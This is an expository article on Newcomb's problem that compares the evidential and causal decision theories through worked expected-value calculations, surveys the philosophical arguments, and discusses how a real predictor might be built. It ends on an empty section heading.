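# Newcomb's problem as a test of causal decision theory and of intelligence measures built on it

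## Newcomb's problem and two ways of calculating expected value

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

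Two leading theories of rational choice recommend opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the results they would cause and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how well the agent can expect to do given that it performs them, and recommends taking only the opaque box. People who follow CDT usually leave with less money, which critics consider a failure of the theory. Some have also used the problem to argue against a formal measure of intelligence that scores an agent's program by its causal expected utility.

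### The set-up

A good deal depends on what has already happened by the time the person chooses. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the sequence in detail:

1. The participant spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may take measurements but may not alter how the participant thinks.
2. The participant leaves the room, and the predictor makes a forecast from the examination and perhaps from the participant's history.
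3. The predictor fills the boxes. After this nobody can change what is in them.
4. The participant enters a second room and has ample time, with pencil and paper, to think the matter over.
5. The participant takes one box or both, and keeps the money.

There are four possible results.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
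| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the bottom cell pays $1,000 more. But a reliable predictor makes two of the four cells rare, so most one-boxers end up in the top left with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers in the bottom right with $1,000.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party Nozick later called the most consequential he had attended. Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then, in 1969, published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles are dominance, which favors an act that does better whatever the state of the world, and maximizing expected utility. Philosophers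 had taken both for granted, and Nozick's paper presented a case in which they conflict. He returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

### Acts, states, credence and utility

An act is an option open to the agent. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the act, determines the outcome. The agent's credence in a state is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the state holds. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability.

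An everyday choice shows why the weights must be chosen carefully. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to having fun and passing, and −2 to having fun and failing. Having fun is better if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), so she concludes that she should not study.

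Her mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and having fun has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Dominance is therefore a safe guide only when the acts do not influence which state occurs.

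The student's studying both causes her to pass and is evidence that she will, so she doesn't have to ask which of the two should determine the weights. The question matters in Newcomb's problem because taking one box is strong evidence that the million is in the opaque box but doesn't cause it to be there. EDT bases the weights on the evidence, while CDT bases them only on causal influence.

### The two formulas

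For EDT, the expected utility of an act A is

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here S is a state, and u(A & S) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does A while S holds. Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that it does A. Σ means that this product is added up over all the states, which must cover every possibility without overlapping.

For CDT, the corresponding quantity is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

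K is again a state, but the list may now include only states that the agent's act does not influence. The weight Cr(K) is the agent's credence in K, with no supposition about the act. When all the states meet this condition, the formulas differ only in the "given A" in the first. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow says that an agent following EDT picks the act that would give the best news about the world, while one following CDT picks the act that would do most to improve it.

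"Will pass" and "will fail" cannot be on the student's list for CDT, because studying influences them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out a general remedy proposed by the philosopher David Lewis. Each K is what he called a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The student might give a credence of 0.2 to "I would pass either way", 0.7 to "I would pass only if I studied" and 0.1 to "I would fail either way". Her studying does not affect which of these is true. The causal sum for studying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and for having fun it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These figures match the earlier ones, so the theories agree on the exam.

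The causal formula has other versions. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested keeping an ordinary list of states and replacing Cr(S | A) with the credence that S would hold *if* the agent were to do A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the versions give equivalent advice whenever a case meets their background assumptions.

Sjölander (2026) gives a statistical version of the distinction in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The evidential expected value of an act is the average utility among agents who actually perform it, and the causal expected value is the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent perform it. For smoking, the evidential calculation compares people who smoke with people who don't, while the causal calculation compares a world where everyone smokes with one where nobody does.

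### The sums for Newcomb's problem

Let utility equal dollars, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of chooser. EDT then gives:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT favors taking only the opaque box by a wide margin. CDT recommends taking both boxes because, for any credence p that the opaque box already contains the million, the expected value is 1,000,000p + 1,000 for two-boxing and 1,000,000p for one-boxing.

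The evidential calculation favors one-boxing even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. If the predictor's accuracy is R, the expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000R, and that of two-boxing is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R). The first is larger when 2,000,000R exceeds 1,001,000, so R only has to be above 0.5005.

| Accuracy R | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
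| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 |

A predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough for the evidential calculation to favor taking only the opaque box, because the prize in that box is a thousand times the visible one. Neal points out that if the ratio were ten to one, as in some versions of the problem, the accuracy threshold would still be only 0.55.

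Nozick wanted a predictor who is almost certain to be right. He supposed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and expects that many people would still take only one. Later writers mostly use figures such as 90%, though Gallow uses 60% in a version without boxes. In Gallow's version, an evil genius hands you an envelope containing a check, which you keep whatever you decide, and you choose whether to give her £1,000. The check is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you would not. EDT, on the standard reading, tells you to pay.

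### What makes a case genuine

Small changes to the story can make the two theories agree, and then the case no longer tests one against the other. Neal lists thirteen conditions that a proper Newcomb problem has to meet. These matter most for the dispute:

- Causation does not run backward in time. The predictor is part of the physical world and has no direct view of the future.
- The contents are fixed before the participant deliberates. If the predictor could still respond to the participant's thinking, that thinking might have a causal effect on the money.
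- The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. (Neal adopts this for simplicity, and small differences do no harm.) A good overall record is not enough. In a crowd where 95% take both boxes, someone who always forecasts two-boxing is right 95% of the time, and every one-boxer still finds an empty box.
- The participant has no private clue to the prediction. Nothing the participant knows about himself or herself, including how the deliberation is going, should shift the probability that the forecast is right, given the choice.
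- Only the participant's own money matters, and utility is linear in it, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.
- There is a single play. Nobody one-boxes to build up a reputation for the next round.

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, which calls the predictor Omega, adds stipulations to rule out side issues. The box with the $1,000 bursts into flames if the participant leaves it behind, so nobody else can pick it up. For each dollar Omega uses, it adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy, so a winner takes nothing from anyone else.

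The private-clue condition is the easiest to break by accident. Neal examines a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a game-show oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra has asked one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's classmates, also philosophers, have just jeered at someone for taking one box. Neal observes that the contestant can infer from this, before deciding anything, that Cassandra expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. She then effectively knows what the opaque box contains, so she should take both boxes under either EDT or CDT.

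Choosing at random causes the same kind of trouble. Nozick ruled it out by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expected to choose that way. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated, but he shows why someone might want it. Suppose half of the participants decide to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee the random outcomes, is right 80% of the time if it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Members of the first group then know that the million is in the opaque box, whatever their random choice turns out to be.

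### Newcomb-like problems

A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the agent's choice is evidence about a fact that the choice does not cause, whether or not it involves boxes or a predictor. The best-known example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses a version in which you get five years in prison if you both confess and one year if you both stay silent. If only one confesses, that person goes free and the other gets eight years. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do whatever you do, you can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years given that you stay silent, and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years given that you confess. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing because your choice does not affect your partner's and confessing shortens your sentence whatever your partner does.

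Gallow mentions a more everyday case, that of Calvinists, who believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among the chosen. Whenever they are tempted, they must choose between a pleasure now and good evidence that they are chosen, even though their choice cannot change whether they are.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a Newcomb problem. José Luis Bermúdez, in the collection that Gallow reviews, counts a decision as one only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he doubts that realistic cases qualify. In the same book, Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that a participant should regard the choice as *causing* the prediction. If so, the theories agree even about the original box problem. Under the broader definition, a case can be Newcomb-like even if both theories recommend the same choice. This is useful because philosophers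 often dispute whether the theories disagree about a case.

### Testing a theory against a case

Philosophers often test a general principle by applying it to particular cases. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, compares this to a judge looking for a rule that gives the right result in all the settled cases and the obvious hypothetical ones. A failure test of a decision theory uses a case whose right answer is supposed to be clear, and the theory fails if it gives a different answer.

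The exam example is a good test of decision rules because hardly anyone doubts that the student should study. A rule that tells her not to, such as dominance without its restriction, must be wrong. Newcomb's problem could count against CDT in the same way only if it were about as clear that one-boxing is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to CDT is that it recommends taking two boxes when taking one is correct. But a Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), treats the same case as a counterexample to evidential theory because it considers two-boxing rational. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues the opposite. Philosophers have debated the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

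When a principle and a judgment about a case conflict, one can also give up the judgment. Nozick, discussing principles in general, allows that if nobody can find an acceptable principle behind a verdict, the verdict may be mistaken. It may also be that nobody has been clever enough to find the principle, and he knows of no mechanical way to tell which. So a defender of CDT who feels drawn to the million can treat that as an intuition to resist, and a defender of EDT can do the same with the extra $1,000.

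Whether a case counts against a decision theory also depends on whether it has to be realistic. Nozick considers the view that principles need to cover only situations that could arise, which would mean that an impossible case can't refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should deal with every possible decision problem, likely or not. Neal tries to avoid the disagreement by describing predictors that someone could build today.

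Sjölander's more basic complaint is that both camps say a theory gets Newcomb's problem right or wrong without saying what it would mean for a theory to perform well. He cites examples on each side, including James Joyce for CDT and Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares against it. Without a stated measure, he argues, such verdicts risk being little more than opinion. Critics of CDT usually have money in mind, and one-boxers do win far more of it. Defenders of CDT accept this but deny that it settles which choice was rational.

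## Why causal decision theory takes both boxes even when the prediction is known to be good

Someone who follows CDT can agree with the one-boxer that the predictor is right 99% of the time, that nearly all one-boxers leave with the million, and that she herself will probably leave with $1,000. She still takes both boxes because she thinks her choice doesn't affect how much is in the opaque box.

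### What the causal reasoner expects to win

By the causal formula, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for any credence p that the opaque box is full. If p is 0.5, the values are $501,000 and $500,000. If p is 0.01, they are $11,000 and $10,000. So the agent can choose without settling on a value for p. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, derives this gap from the single assumption that the choice has no causal influence on what the boxes contain.

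The predictor's record affects p, the agent's credence that the box is full. If she thinks she will take one box with probability q, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, then p should be 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

| Probability that she will take one box (q) | Credence that the box is full (p) | Causal value of one box | Causal value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
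| 100% | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 108,000 | 109,000 |
| 0% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

She might begin undecided, with q at 50%. She works out that two-boxing is better by $1,000 and notices that she is therefore about to take both boxes. The predictor has very likely foreseen this, so p falls along with q until her expected payoff is $11,000, and she will most likely leave with just $1,000. With a perfect predictor, p would drop to zero and she would expect exactly $1,000. But leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't put a million in the box, so she still prefers both boxes by $1,000.

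For someone sure that she will take both boxes, EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000, but the two theories value one-boxing differently. EDT values it at $990,000, which is what one-boxers win on average. CDT values it at $10,000, which is what she would win on average if she took only the opaque box already in front of her, since that box is probably empty.

A two-boxer doesn't need to hope that she has fooled the predictor. She wins $1,001,000 only if it misjudged her, but taking both boxes would still be worth $1,000 more to her than taking one if she were certain that it had judged her correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects some philosophers' view that a perfect predictor reduces the choice to one between a million and a thousand, because a one-boxer who was certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Lewis, as Price quotes him, thought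 it rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

### Why the decision is stable

A decision is ratifiable if it still looks best after the agent considers what choosing it reveals. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and Paul Weirich and William Harper later combined it with the causal formula. In their version, an option is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility given that the agent takes it.

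Two-boxing passes, as the last row of the table shows, but one-boxing fails. Someone who is sure she will take one box should be 99% confident that it contains the million, so taking both boxes is worth $991,000 to her and taking one is worth $990,000.

In some problems, CDT's recommendation can change with what the agent is inclined to do. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who is very good at predicting where people will go, has already picked the city to wait in. If the man leans toward Aleppo, he should expect to meet Death there, so Damascus looks safer, and the reverse is true if he leans toward Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's inclination changes how much she expects to win, but CDT always ranks taking both boxes higher.

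Jeffrey, who had developed the evidential theory, used a ratifiability test to make it recommend two-boxing as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that the test doesn't make the evidential and causal theories agree in every case, and the causal theorist James Joyce argued that the motivation for the test is itself causal. If Joyce is right, the test gives little independent support for two-boxing. In the causal version of the test, one-boxing fails only because the agent holds the contents of the box fixed while she compares her options, and one-boxers object to holding them fixed.

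### Three ways of holding the contents fixed

The calculation uses the same p for both options. Causal theorists have justified this in several ways.

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's suggestion of using counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the agent did something. To judge a counterfactual, you keep history fixed up to the moment of choice, change only the choice, and let events run on from there. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that the exam example comes from, contrasts two ways of supposing that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If it *had* built them, Hitler would probably have used them. But if it *did* build them, something must have stopped him, since we know he never used any.

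Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given that you choose an act, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would occur if you chose it. Learning that you take one box makes it likely that the million is there. But the counterfactual "if you took one box, the million would be there" is true only if the million is there already, so its probability is p, the probability that the million is already there. The corresponding counterfactual for two-boxing has the same probability. On this view, it is a mistake to infer that the past would have been different if you had chosen differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to standing at the edge of a cliff and supposing that if you jumped, you would be wearing a parachute.

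Lewis's 1981 version uses the dependency hypotheses described earlier. Price notes that Newcomb's problem needs only two, one that the opaque box is empty and one that it contains the million. The agent's credence in each hypothesis stays the same whichever act she is evaluating. Lewis insisted on this because replacing Cr(K) with Cr(K | A) would turn the causal formula back into the evidential one.

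It also matters which states go on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redraws the problem with these:

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

When the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", neither act dominates. Assigning 99% to "right" for both acts gives the evidential values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But these states are not dependency hypotheses, because the choice partly determines which one holds. If the million is in the box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Gibbard and Harper's formula still works with these states because it can weight them differently for each act. If p is the probability that the million is in the box, the probability that the prediction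 would be right is p if the agent were to take one box and 1 − p if she were to take both. The expected value of two-boxing is again $1,000 higher.

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw one for Newcomb's problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both the decision and the prediction, and from these to the payoff. EDT conditions on the decision, which gives information about the predisposition and so about the prediction. CDT treats the decision as an intervention from outside, which cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the decision, and everything the decision doesn't influence keeps the probability it had. In the equations Sjölander uses, an intervention deletes the equation that determines the act and puts a fixed value for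 the act into all the others.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could in principle estimate causal values. You would find agents similar to yourself, randomly assign each to take one box or both, and record what they win. The predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. The opaque box would then be full about equally often in the two groups, and those who took both boxes would win about $1,000 more on average.

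### The argument step by step

Without the formulas, the argument for two-boxing is this:

1. The contents of the opaque box are already settled.
2. Your choice cannot affect them.
3. Only the effects of an act give you reason to perform it or avoid it.
4. The only relevant effect of your choice is whether you also get the $1,000, and you prefer more money to less.

So you should take both boxes.

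Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, points out that CDT needs only that the prediction be causally independent of the choice, and that putting the prediction first just makes this independence vivid. The student's argument against studying failed because passing depended causally on whether she studied.

### A friend who can see into the box

Suppose a friend helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. If the opaque box is empty, she will signal that you should take both, because you then get $1,000 instead of nothing. If it is full, she will give the same signal, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. You know what she will advise without seeing the signal, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that you should follow that advice even if no such friend exists. The textbook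 traces the point about a better-informed friend to Nozick.

People who lack information usually can't just do what a fully informed person would advise. In the textbook's example, miners are in one of several shafts. If you had all the facts, you would block the shaft they are in, but if you don't know which one that is, it is arguably best to block none. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what is in the box, but you do know that a fully informed person would advise taking both boxes.

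Kalelkar compared the puzzle to the double-slit experiment in physics, where intuition can be wrong. Scientific American (1974) responded with a version in which the far side of the box is transparent and somebody has been staring into it for a week. It objected that Kalelkar's argument would make this version a significantly different decision problem, when it seems not to be one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the awkward consequence that it sometimes recommends paying to avoid free information. In the textbook's version of a case it credits to Brian Skyrms, a predictor who is right 95% of the time threatens to show you what is in the opaque box before you choose, unless you pay £100,000. If an evidential reasoner doesn't pay, she will see the contents and take both boxes, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what is in them. A good predictor will have foreseen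 this and probably left the opaque box empty, so she can expect only about £51,000. If she pays, she can take just the opaque box and expect £850,000 after the payment. A causal reasoner would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she would pay nothing.

One-boxers can reply that people who take the friend's advice nearly always find the box empty, which is a version of the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer. But to show where the argument for two-boxing goes wrong, they need to reject one of its premises.

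### Whether the choice affects the prediction

Hardly anyone disputes that the contents of the boxes are already settled, because the problem stipulates it. Price nevertheless holds that the choice causes the prediction. On his account of causation, B depends causally on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as evidence about B. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so it counts as a cause of the million's being there, and CDT itself then recommends one-boxing.

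Price supports this with an analogy to chance. You may bet for free on a fair coin, and you win $100 for a correct bet on heads or $50 for a correct bet on tails. A reliable source with a crystal ball then tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the times you bet, whichever side you choose. If you go by the known chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. If you go by the tip, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50.

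Lewis held that someone with this kind of foreknowledge should follow it rather than the chances. Price thinks that decisions should follow evidence rather than causation for the same reason. He allows people to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", on which the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. But he argues that they must then explain why causes in this sense should guide decisions when the evidence favors the other act.

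Joyce replies, in a passage Price quotes, that a one-boxer who has won the million must believe that she would have won it whatever she did, so leaving the other box behind cost her $1,000. Joyce's definition of a Newcomb problem also requires the decision maker to believe that her act won't affect the prediction. If Price convinces her that it will, she faces a different problem, one in which CDT has always recommended taking one box. Lewis considered cases of foreknowledge, such as the coin, more troublesome than Newcomb's problem and had no firm view about how decision theory should treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Adam Bales and Gallow have since argued that CDT can handle them as it stands.

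The friend would see nothing happen in the box when you decided, which seems to count against Price too. But Price accepts the philosopher Michael Dummett's condition that you can coherently think you influence a past event only if you can't find out beforehand whether it happened. If you could read the friend's signal and learn that the million was there, you could take both boxes anyway and break the correlation. A real signal would therefore change the problem, so Price need not accept that an imaginary friend's advice settles the original one. A causal theorist will answer that the money in the box doesn't depend on who can see it.

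Price's conclusion also covers fewer cases than one might expect. His test is whether one-boxers would still get rich if a random device had made their choices. They would if the predictor were a seer who could foresee the device's output, and in that case he recommends taking one box. In the trial that MacDermott and colleagues describe, by contrast, the predictor can't foresee the assignments. A predictor that extrapolates from ordinary evidence about people would also fail to predict random choices. Price accepts that semi-realistic versions of Newcomb's problem fail this test, and in those versions his account agrees with CDT that one should take both boxes.

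Price challenges the premise that only effects give reasons to act. In the seer case, his redefinition doesn't show that the choice affects the box's contents in the ordinary sense, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Spohn's case for one-boxing within causal theory

Spohn accepts CDT and was a committed two-boxer from 1976, but he came to think that causal theorists had been using the wrong graph. They usually treat deciding and acting as one event. Spohn separates them, and in his graph the decision causes both the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then leads the predictor to fill it, without backward causation, so someone who wants the money should decide to take one box.

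Spohn thinks the idea is easier to accept in the toxin puzzle, invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain-reading device checks your intention, and you get the reward whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and knowing this makes it hard to form the intention tonight. Spohn replies that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. A decision made before midnight causes both the reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, so a rational person decides to drink and does so at noon.

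The obvious objection is that the timing differs from the toxin puzzle, where you hear the offer before the device reads your mind. In Newcomb's problem, you may start thinking about the choice only when you are standing in front of the boxes, and a decision made then is too late to cause the prediction.

Spohn raises this objection himself. He suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation uncovers the commitment, much as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before you ever thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious, because a participant who really is undecided has no earlier decision for the predictor to have detected. If she does have one, the useful advice would have been to commit to one box before the predictor examined her. A causal theorist can agree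 with that and still recommend taking both boxes now.

Ellery Eells offered an alternative to Spohn's graph, supposing that some further factor causes both the prediction and the decision. On that graph, if an agent knows the state of mind she is deciding from, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so two-boxing is the better choice.

### Whether only effects matter

Evidential theorists can accept all the facts about the boxes and deny that only an act's effects give reasons for choosing it. You want as much money as possible, and you are almost certain to get more if you take one box. They argue that it is hard to see why it should matter that the choice indicates the million without causing it. They can also appeal to Jeffrey's account of utility, on which an act's evidential expected utility equals its desirability to the agent. Defenders of CDT who accept this account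 therefore have to say that rational people sometimes choose an act when a more desirable one is available.

Causal theorists reply that an act can be desirable as news without causing anything good. Terence Horgan objected that their attempts to justify two-boxing always return to the same counterfactuals, such as "I would have been $1,000 poorer", which one-boxers don't accept as a guide to choosing. Lewis agreed that neither side could move the other by argument and called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

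A case without any boxes may test the premise better. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. Suppose you believe this and get a little pleasure from smoking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns these utilities:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |

If your credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't, the evidential value of smoking is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−9) = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2. EDT seems to recommend giving up smoking, although smoking makes you better off by one unit whether or not you get cancer. Abstaining would only give you less evidence that you have the gene.

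The tickle defense is a good evidentialist answer to this example. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, then noticing the desire (the "tickle") already gives you evidence about the gene, and acting on it adds none. Your credence in cancer is then the same whether you smoke or not, so EDT recommends smoking too. Price similarly argues that agents who treat their own choice as evidence of the gene have made a mistake about probability, and that EDT is not to blame.

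The defense may undermine the case for one-boxing, though. Eells applied it to Newcomb's problem and concluded that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires should take both boxes even by the evidential formula. Lewis and others objected that decision theory should also apply to people who don't know themselves that well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Huttegger notes that the theories may still recommend different choices if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she makes decisions. The evidential formula can then still favor taking one box, and its defenders have to explain why she should give up $1,000 for good news about a box whose contents she cannot change.

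## Whether such a predictor could exist, and how people choose

Newcomb's problem would be weak evidence against CDT if nobody could ever face it. Even philosophers who want decision theory to cover impossible cases need a case described clearly enough to judge. J. L. Mackie (1977), whom Neal quotes, denied that any conceivable situation fits everything the story seems to specify when the predictor is highly accurate. Arif Ahmed (2014), who defends one-boxing, called the case science-fictional even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, and said no real person would ever face it.

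Bermúdez (2018) doubted that Mackie had covered every possibility but saw little point in inventing more elaborate accounts of a mysterious predictor. He examined real-life decisions that others had proposed as Newcomb problems and argued that none qualifies. He challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person in it could take her own choice as strong evidence of what had been predicted.

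Neal responds to the challenge by considering a less accurate predictor. EDT and CDT lead to different choices when the accuracy is above 50.05%, and he thinks that someone with enough money and few scruples could exceed that accuracy today.

### Predicting people from the groups they belong to

The predictor sorts participants into groups using ordinary facts about them. It might record whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimeters. These four yes-or-no facts make 16 groups. A fact can help predict a choice without influencing it. Height, for example, is a clue to sex, which may be related to how people choose.

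The predictor also needs to know what share of each group takes one box. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, because hypothetical answers often differ from real choices. Neal suggests some deception instead:

1. The predictor tells a sample of people from each group that its accuracy is, say, 70%. It backs this up with fake evidence, such as bribed witnesses who claim to have taken part.
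2. These people make their choices, believing the problem to be genuine, and the predictor records the shares.
3. It works out whether those shares would really allow 70% accuracy. If they wouldn't, it tries a lower figure on new people.
4. When the announced accuracy matches the achievable one, it starts genuine sessions. Later participants then have a true record to go on.

People may choose differently when the announced accuracy changes, so the predictor's actual accuracy could conceivably never match the announced accuracy above 50.05%. Neal considers this unlikely.

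Going with the majority in each group usually makes the predictor better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. To even this out, it has to randomize. Let w be a group's share of the population, q the share of its members who take one box, and p the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. Then

accuracy for one-boxers = Σ pqw / Σ qw

accuracy for two-boxers = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ (1 − q)w

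In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in group A, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in group B, where 55% do. One-boxers therefore make up 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15 of the population. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B, it is right about 0.11/0.15 = 73% of one-boxers and 0.76/0.85 = 89% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of group A, it is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy possible from group membership alone.

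Those shares are invented, and nobody has run the scheme. The nearest thing to real data comes from an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992). After 40 people had answered dozens of questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, the researchers gave them a small Newcomb problem and told them, falsely, that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, as Neal points out, because the rule was chosen using the same 40 people it was tested on. But even a much lower accuracy would exceed 50.05%.

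### What the participant may know

If a participant knows that she is in group B and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in B, she no longer faces a Newcomb problem, because she can infer what her opaque box contains, like the philosophy student Cassandra questioned.

However, she can know the whole method as long as she doesn't know her own group. This is realistic if the groups depend on something like brain volume or gene variants. Before choosing, she thinks she has a 20% chance of being in B. Taking one box raises this to 0.11/0.15, or 73%, because one-boxers are much more common in B. The probability that the box is full is then 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77, which equals the predictor's accuracy. By the same calculation, the box is 77% likely to be empty if she two-boxes.

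She might instead know her group but have little idea how its members choose. Her own choice is then evidence about how they choose, and so about the forecast. Neal calculates how confident she should be that the predictor is right about her if it is 70% accurate and she started by treating every possible share of one-boxers in each group as equally likely. With two groups of the same size, she should be exactly 70% confident, whatever she chooses. With an 80/20 split, she should be 71.7% confident if she is in the large group and 63.1% if she is in the small one. Her confidence can differ much more from 70% if she has strong expectations about her group. In one of his examples, a two-boxer in the small group should be only 28.7% confident that the predictor is right.

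Real participants also know much about themselves that the predictor doesn't. One may have grown up around fringe religious ideas, and another may think of an argument for two-boxing that seems too clever for anyone to have foreseen. Neal considers such private knowledge the biggest threat to his scheme. The predictor can reduce this threat by keeping the groups secret, or by making them so narrow that an "unusual" trait is common within its group. Neal accepts that whether this would work on actual people is an empirical question, and he claims only that such a case is easy to imagine.

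That is a good answer to Ahmed's remark about science fiction. It also answers Bermúdez's challenge for participants who see themselves as typical of the people the predictor studied, though many may not. It doesn't address Mackie's doubt, which was about a predictor who is nearly always right.

### One prediction for everyone

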